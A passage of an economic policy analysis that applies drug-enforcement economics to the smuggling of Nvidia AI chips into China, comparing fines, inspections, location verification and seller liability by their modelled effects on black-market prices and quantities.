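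The price elasticity of demand measures how much a higher price reduces the quantity sold. Estimates for illegal drugs vary widely, but Becker and colleagues put the central estimate at about −0.5. At that elasticity, a 15% price rise cuts the quantity sold by 7.5%. Buyers then spend about 6% more in total, since 1.15 × 0.925 is 1.064. If the elasticity were −1.5, the same price rise would cut the quantity sold by 22.5% and total spending by 11%.

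Tougher enforcement can increase total spending on smuggled chips even as fewer are smuggled. Smugglers who avoid punishment earn more because the price has risen to cover penalties they don't incur.

Becker and colleagues conclude that, at an elasticity of −0.5, a war on drugs is worthwhile only if the harm from drug use is more than twice its value to users. This does not apply to chips, because it treats the costs borne by dealers and users as losses to society. An American government trying to keep chips out of China has little reason to count a Shenzhen broker's spending on false paperwork as a loss.

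### What happened to drug prices

The theory predicts that tougher enforcement makes drugs more expensive, but in the United States they became cheaper. Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that a cocaine seller's risk of imprisonment was more than five times as high in 2005 as in 1985. Over the same period, the price of cocaine fell by three quarters. Falling demand does not explain this well, because the price fell most steeply in the 1980s, when total consumption was growing.

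Violence may explain part of it. In one breakdown of cocaine's retail price in 1990, compensation for physical danger made up 33% and for the risk of prison 24%. If the trade became less violent as dealers grew older, they could have accepted lower pay even while the risk of prison rose. Dealers may also be slow to react to a harsher law because those who charge too little for the risk of prison still make money every week until they are arrested, whereas a shop that undercharges goes bankrupt.

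*Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?* (Pollack and Reuter, 2014) reviewed the studies that had tried to measure this directly. Prohibition keeps drug prices far above what a legal market would charge, but the review found little evidence that a higher risk of arrest, imprisonment or seizure raises them further, even at the level of the trade that police target. The studies were few and had serious problems, so the review does not rule out an effect. Aziani (2026), in an assessment of Reuter's work, concludes that lighter enforcement can achieve many of the benefits of prohibition.

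American enforcement against chip smuggling may not yet have reached that lighter level. Caulkins and Reuter report that a kilogram of cocaine cost less than $1,500 when it left Colombia and about $15,000 when it arrived in Miami, although a courier would carry a kilogram of legal goods for under $50. Smuggled chips sold for 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price, according to Epoch AI. The discouraging results on drug enforcement come from a country that had already made drug smuggling very costly, so they are weak evidence that the first serious effort against chip smugglers would be wasted.

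The timing of enforcement may also matter. Drug prices rise with the amount of enforcement per kilogram, so if a market grows tenfold while enforcement grows fivefold, each dealer's risk falls by half. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, so enforcement would have had to grow as fast to keep the risk per chip constant. Caulkins and Reuter argue that enforcement is probably most effective while a market is small and buyers and sellers have trouble finding each other, though they admit there is little direct evidence. They also think smugglers are most likely to be arrested the first few times they use a new route. Both points favour acting quickly when a new chip goes on sale or a new transit country appears in the trade records.

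### How chips differ from drugs

When one government destroys coca fields, farmers elsewhere plant more, but nobody else can make an Nvidia chip. Grunewald and Fist put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 80% to 95% and note that all the evidence of AI chip smuggling up to mid-2025 involved its products.

Seizures also cost chip smugglers far more than they cost cocaine smugglers. Cocaine costs about $1 a gram leaving Colombia and sells for over $100 a gram in Chicago, so losing 10% of it on the way out adds only about 11 cents to the cost of each delivered gram. Losing 10% of a shipment of $25,000 chips adds about $2,800 to the cost of each delivered chip, or 7% of a $40,000 resale price.

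Drug researchers disagree about how a cost early in the supply chain affects the final price. If each dealer passes on only the dollar increase, a 50% rise in the import price of heroin raises the street price by about 5%. If each dealer keeps the same percentage markup, the street price rises by 50%. The disagreement matters less for chips, because the maker's price is more than half of the resale price. A 10% increase in what smugglers pay for a chip would raise its resale price by 6% on the first theory and 10% on the second.

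Each chip also has an identity that sellers and inspectors can check, and customers who want to train large models need thousands of chips, which makes their orders hard to hide. But Epoch AI cites a vendor whose customers bought 200 or 300 chips at a time, and a patient buyer could collect chips from a network of small dealers.

Withholding repair service would raise the cost of running smuggled chips but would not make them useless. A smuggler's customer cannot easily return a broken server to Nvidia, but *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by the computer-hardware outlet GamersNexus, found independent repair shops in China that salvage parts from dead boards and modify them by hand. These shops break no Chinese law.

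Cutting supply at the source is difficult mainly because smugglers take so little of it, which Epoch AI estimates at about 3% of the world's AI computing power. Nvidia could not stop smuggling by selling slightly fewer chips, because smugglers would outbid honest customers for those still on sale. Sellers have to identify which sales would supply smugglers, or stop selling to whole countries. In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly halted server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries (Stan 2026, *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*), and no government has a comparable way to stop cocaine production.

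### What smuggled chips have cost

In 2023, press reports described small sales of tens of chips, mostly A100s. Larger deals followed in 2024, but Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips still did not cost much more than chips bought legally in the United States, and that buyers received them within weeks. That fits a market in which smugglers ran little risk and could get all the chips they wanted. Markups still varied widely, at 28% and 106% in the two deals for which Epoch AI gives figures that allow a comparison.

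The H20 restriction of April to July 2025 increased demand for smuggled chips without an obvious jump in price. Epoch AI estimates that the $1 billion of smuggled chips reported for those months amounted to about 24,000 chips, more than half of them B200s. That is an average of roughly $42,000 per chip. Demand seemed to fall when the US lifted the restriction, but it is unclear whether it recovered after China also restricted the H20.

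Three months after the Supermicro indictment, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported that the price of five-year-old A100 servers had tripled to as much as $82,000, following the smuggling crackdown and a customs freeze. Chinese buyers were also using gaming cards for AI work. Banned Blackwell chips cost about twice the ordinary price that month, according to *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

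The autumn figures are much higher. In late November, vendors in Shenzhen were asking $3 million to $3.4 million for a server with eight B300s, up from $2 million two months earlier. The same server costs $500,000 to $600,000 in the United States. *Banned Nvidia Chips Are Still on Sale in Shenzhen* (Shalev, 2026) cites the Washington Post for these prices, and *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) puts the markup at five to six times the American price. The price of the RTX 5090, a gaming card, rose 150% in five months, according to *Nvidia chip smuggling migrates to Europe and RTX 5090 rises 150%* (Radar Digital).

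Scarcity is a better explanation for a markup this large than fear of punishment. Fewer servers are available to smugglers than Chinese buyers want, so the price rises until enough buyers give up. Fear of punishment cannot account for the markup, because if smugglers lose 4% of their servers, they would have to expect a penalty of about $63 million for each lost server to justify a price of $3.2 million. Some of the markup may also go to insiders who can still obtain servers, which would leave less for the dealer in Shenzhen.

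The timing suggests that enforcement contributed but does not prove it. China was also restricting Nvidia chips to promote its own, and a freeze at Chinese customs could raise prices just as an American crackdown would. Demand for AI computing was growing too. Suppose the black-market price of the best chips rose from 1.75 to 5.5 times the lawful price. At a price elasticity of −0.5, buyers would take about 44% fewer chips if demand were otherwise unchanged, but about 13% more if demand had doubled. The quotes are also asking prices in an electronics market, and a company ordering hundreds of servers probably pays less.

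### Substitutes and the smuggling premium

How much buyers cut back when prices rise depends on what else they can use. Nobody has published an elasticity for smuggled AI chips. The founder of DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, said in 2024 that money "has never been the problem for us" and that bans on advanced chips were. In mid-2025, according to Grunewald and Fist, the best banned chip was two to three times as powerful for training as the best Chinese one, and Chinese developers had trained only two of 22 notable models on Chinese chips. This suggests that the largest AI companies would pay much more before buying fewer chips. A start-up with a fixed budget would have to cut back at once.

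Legal Nvidia chips are the closest substitute for smuggled ones. *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (Fadilpasic, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Nvidia had begun shipping some AI chips to China again, under tight conditions. A buyer who can get an H200 with a licence and a warranty has little reason to pay extra for a smuggled one. Looser controls therefore reduce the smuggling premium and smugglers' profits without any arrests, but they do so by letting more chips into China. If licensed sales rise by 200,000 chips and smuggling falls by 50,000, China gets 150,000 more chips overall.

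Becker and colleagues show that a tax on legal sales can discourage consumption as much as a ban, or more, while the government collects money that would otherwise go to criminals. For chips, the result depends on the size of the tax. If smuggled H200s sell for $40,000, the government could license sales and set the tax so that a legal chip costs $39,000. Chinese buyers would end up with almost the same number of chips, and the smugglers would lose the business. But the tariff on these sales is 25%, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), which brings the price of a $25,000 chip to $31,250. Buyers would want about 13% more chips at that price than at $40,000, even at a price elasticity of −0.5. Officials can limit sales by refusing licences, but buyers who are refused will go back to the smugglers.

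Renting servers abroad is another substitute for smuggling chips, and the November 2026 rule has shown how the rental and smuggling markets interact. Stan reports that after the rule took effect, owners put up for sale thousands of B300s meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies. Rental prices in Asia dipped as the data centres looked for American customers. The rule thus made B300s easier to find outside China and gave Chinese companies more reason to want them inside the country, both of which make smuggling more profitable. If front companies buy some of the surplus servers, a rule that closed off renting will have helped supply smugglers, so inspectors would do well to find out who is buying them.

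Huawei's chips matter more over several years than over a few months. Grunewald and Fist cite estimates that dies made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could yield 750,000 to 1.1 million Huawei Ascend 910C chips, but Huawei cannot quickly increase production when smuggled chips become scarce. As Chinese production grows, demand for smuggled chips should become more elastic, and a given price rise will then reduce smuggling more but China's total computing power less.

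### Five designs compared

The $40,000 chip can serve as a baseline for comparing enforcement designs. The comparison assumes that the $10,000 penalty for each lost chip consists of $7,000 in fines that the authorities collect and $3,000 for the cost of prison. The prison figure is based on a scheme that moves 3,000 chips and has ten members, each of whom would pay $0.9 million to avoid the average sentence. It is small because the total is divided among so many chips. The model also assumes that punishment is certain once the chips are lost, which overstates the effect of penalties.

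Three of the designs make smuggling more expensive:

- *Fourfold fines* raise the fines collected from $7,000 to $28,000 per lost chip. This goes further than the bill in Congress, which would double the maximum.
- *Longer sentences* double the average time in prison from 23 months to 46. With discounting, this raises the prison cost from $3,000 to about $5,400 per chip. In the optimistic case, more defendants also cooperate, and the chance of losing a shipment rises from 4% to 4.5%.
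- *Doubled inspections* raise the chance of losing a shipment to 8% if they happen before the chips leave and smugglers cannot avoid them. The pessimistic figure is 5%, because most inspections now come after delivery and smugglers can change routes.

The other two designs limit how many chips smugglers can get. With *location verification*, sellers stop supplying a company once its chips stop reporting their location, so a front company gets one order instead of ten. In the table, this blocks an estimated 10% to 40% of the chips smugglers would otherwise obtain. With *seller liability*, sellers face penalties for failing to check a buyer's premises and owners, and these checks can stop even the first order. The estimates for this design run from 10% to 60%, with the low end applying if sellers merely collect forged papers. All these percentages are guesses, since nobody has tested either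 measure against smugglers.

The pessimistic column uses an elasticity of −0.5 and the optimistic column −1.5. Because some of the changes are large, the calculation holds the elasticity constant along the demand curve rather than multiplying each change by the elasticity. "Displacement" is the share of the effect that smugglers undo by changing routes, companies or personnel.

| Design | Change in risk or supply (pessimistic / optimistic) | Displacement | Price | Quantity |
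|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold fines | Penalty per lost chip rises to $31,000 | All / none | 0% / +2% | 0% / −3% |
| Longer sentences | Penalty rises to $12,400 / and loss risk to 4.5% | Half / none | +0.1% / +1% | Under −0.1% / −1% |
| Doubled inspections | Loss risk rises to 5% / 8% | Three-quarters / none | +1% / +5% | −1% / −8% |
| Location verification | 10% / 40% of supply blocked | Half / a quarter | +11% / +27% | −5% / −30% |
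| Seller liability | 10% / 60% of supply blocked | Three-fifths / a third | +9% / +41% | −4% / −40% |

Fines and sentences do little in either column because smugglers discount them for the small chance of being caught. Inspections do better. The last two designs have the largest effects, but mostly because of the table's assumptions about sellers. If nine-tenths of blocked orders go through anyway because refused smugglers find another supplier, even the optimistic version of seller liability cuts the flow by only 6%, and effective inspections would be better. The effect of location verification would rise or fall with the share of smugglers who depend on repeat orders.

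When enforcement adds to smugglers' costs, elasticity determines how much the number of smuggled chips falls. Inspections that raise the loss risk to 8% cut the quantity by 8% at an elasticity of −1.5 but by under 3% at −0.5. When enforcement limits supply, elasticity determines how much the price rises. A 30% cut in supply raises the price by 27% at −1.5 and doubles it at −0.5. A doubled price would tempt more people to look for a way around the limit, so even in the optimistic case the table includes some displacement for designs that limit supply.

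Some displacement has already happened. Sellers began sending shipments through Europe in late 2025 and have since increased them, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia chip smugglers are now buying in Europe* (2026). This seems to add costs, since the European routes carry fewer chips and require local assembly of the servers, Radar Digital reports. If a detour costs $2,000 per chip, stricter enforcement in Malaysia cannot raise the price in China by much more than that while the detour stays open.

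At November 2026 prices, fines and sentences would deter smugglers even less. Quadrupling the fines would cost a smuggler an average of about $7,000 more per eight-chip server, out of a gross margin of around $2.6 million. When scarcity sets the price, a new cost reduces smugglers' profits but barely changes the number of chips they smuggle. A broker who could still buy a B300 server at the American price, and risked losing only the server, would break even at an 83% chance of losing it. Doubling the current risk would not deter that broker, but a seller's refusal to supply the server would.

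The designs also support each other. An inspector who finds an empty data centre adds to one smuggler's losses, but if BIS then tells every seller to stop supplying that company and its owners, the same visit also reduces supply. Funding inspections deters smugglers only if agents are available to carry them out, and Shalev reports that the Commerce Department moved export-control agents onto Secretary Lutnick's security detail.

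Becker and colleagues recommend concentrating enforcement on marginal suppliers, those who would quit first if costs rose. They are usually small, new and financially weak. Raising a large, efficient smuggler's costs mainly reduces its profit, because the weaker suppliers set the market price. This argument is reasonable for fines but weaker for shutting down a network. For example, small dealers could not quickly have replaced the tens of thousands of chips that allegedly passed through the Supermicro scheme.

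### Whether a higher price is a success

A high price limits how much computing power Chinese buyers can get. With $1 billion, a company could buy about 1,800 B300 servers at the American price but only about 310 at $3.2 million each, a loss of more than four-fifths of the computing power. The buyers who turned to old A100s and gaming cards in June evidently could not get or afford what they wanted. By this measure, a crackdown that raised the price fivefold would have achieved much of its purpose even if smuggling continued.

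A price rise drives out the buyers who value the chips least or have the least money, such as start-ups and university laboratories. Those who remain may be the ones Washington worries about most. Journalists found banned B300s in the network of state-owned China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. A military laboratory that needs 50 chips can probably pay any price in this market. A high price may therefore do very little to keep chips from the Chinese military, though it may do a lot to slow Chinese AI as a whole.

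The extra money also strengthens the smugglers. Grunewald and Fist estimated that even at the modest premiums of 2024, smugglers could spend more than 15 times as much on their operations as BIS could on enforcing the chip controls. A dealer earning $2 million on a server can afford a convincing data centre, a real company history and large bribes.

Buyers adapt too. Chatham House argues that controls on hardware push Chinese developers towards more efficient models, and that no single point of control will work for long. It cites DeepSeek, which released a strong model at far lower cost than its American competitors. But Grunewald and Fist point out that DeepSeek trained that model on chips bought legally before October 2023, and would have built a better one with better chips. Efficiency also gives developers a reason to want more chips, because they can do more with each one. The argument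 is stronger for Huawei, because each increase in the price of a smuggled chip makes a slower Chinese one a better bargain and brings Huawei customers whose orders pay for its next design.

Officials could judge success better by watching prices and quantities together. If the price in Shenzhen rises while trade records point to less diversion, supply has probably tightened. If price and diversion both rise, demand is growing faster than enforcement. A falling price could mean that buyers have found legal or Chinese chips, or that smuggling has become easier. Trade records would help distinguish these cases.
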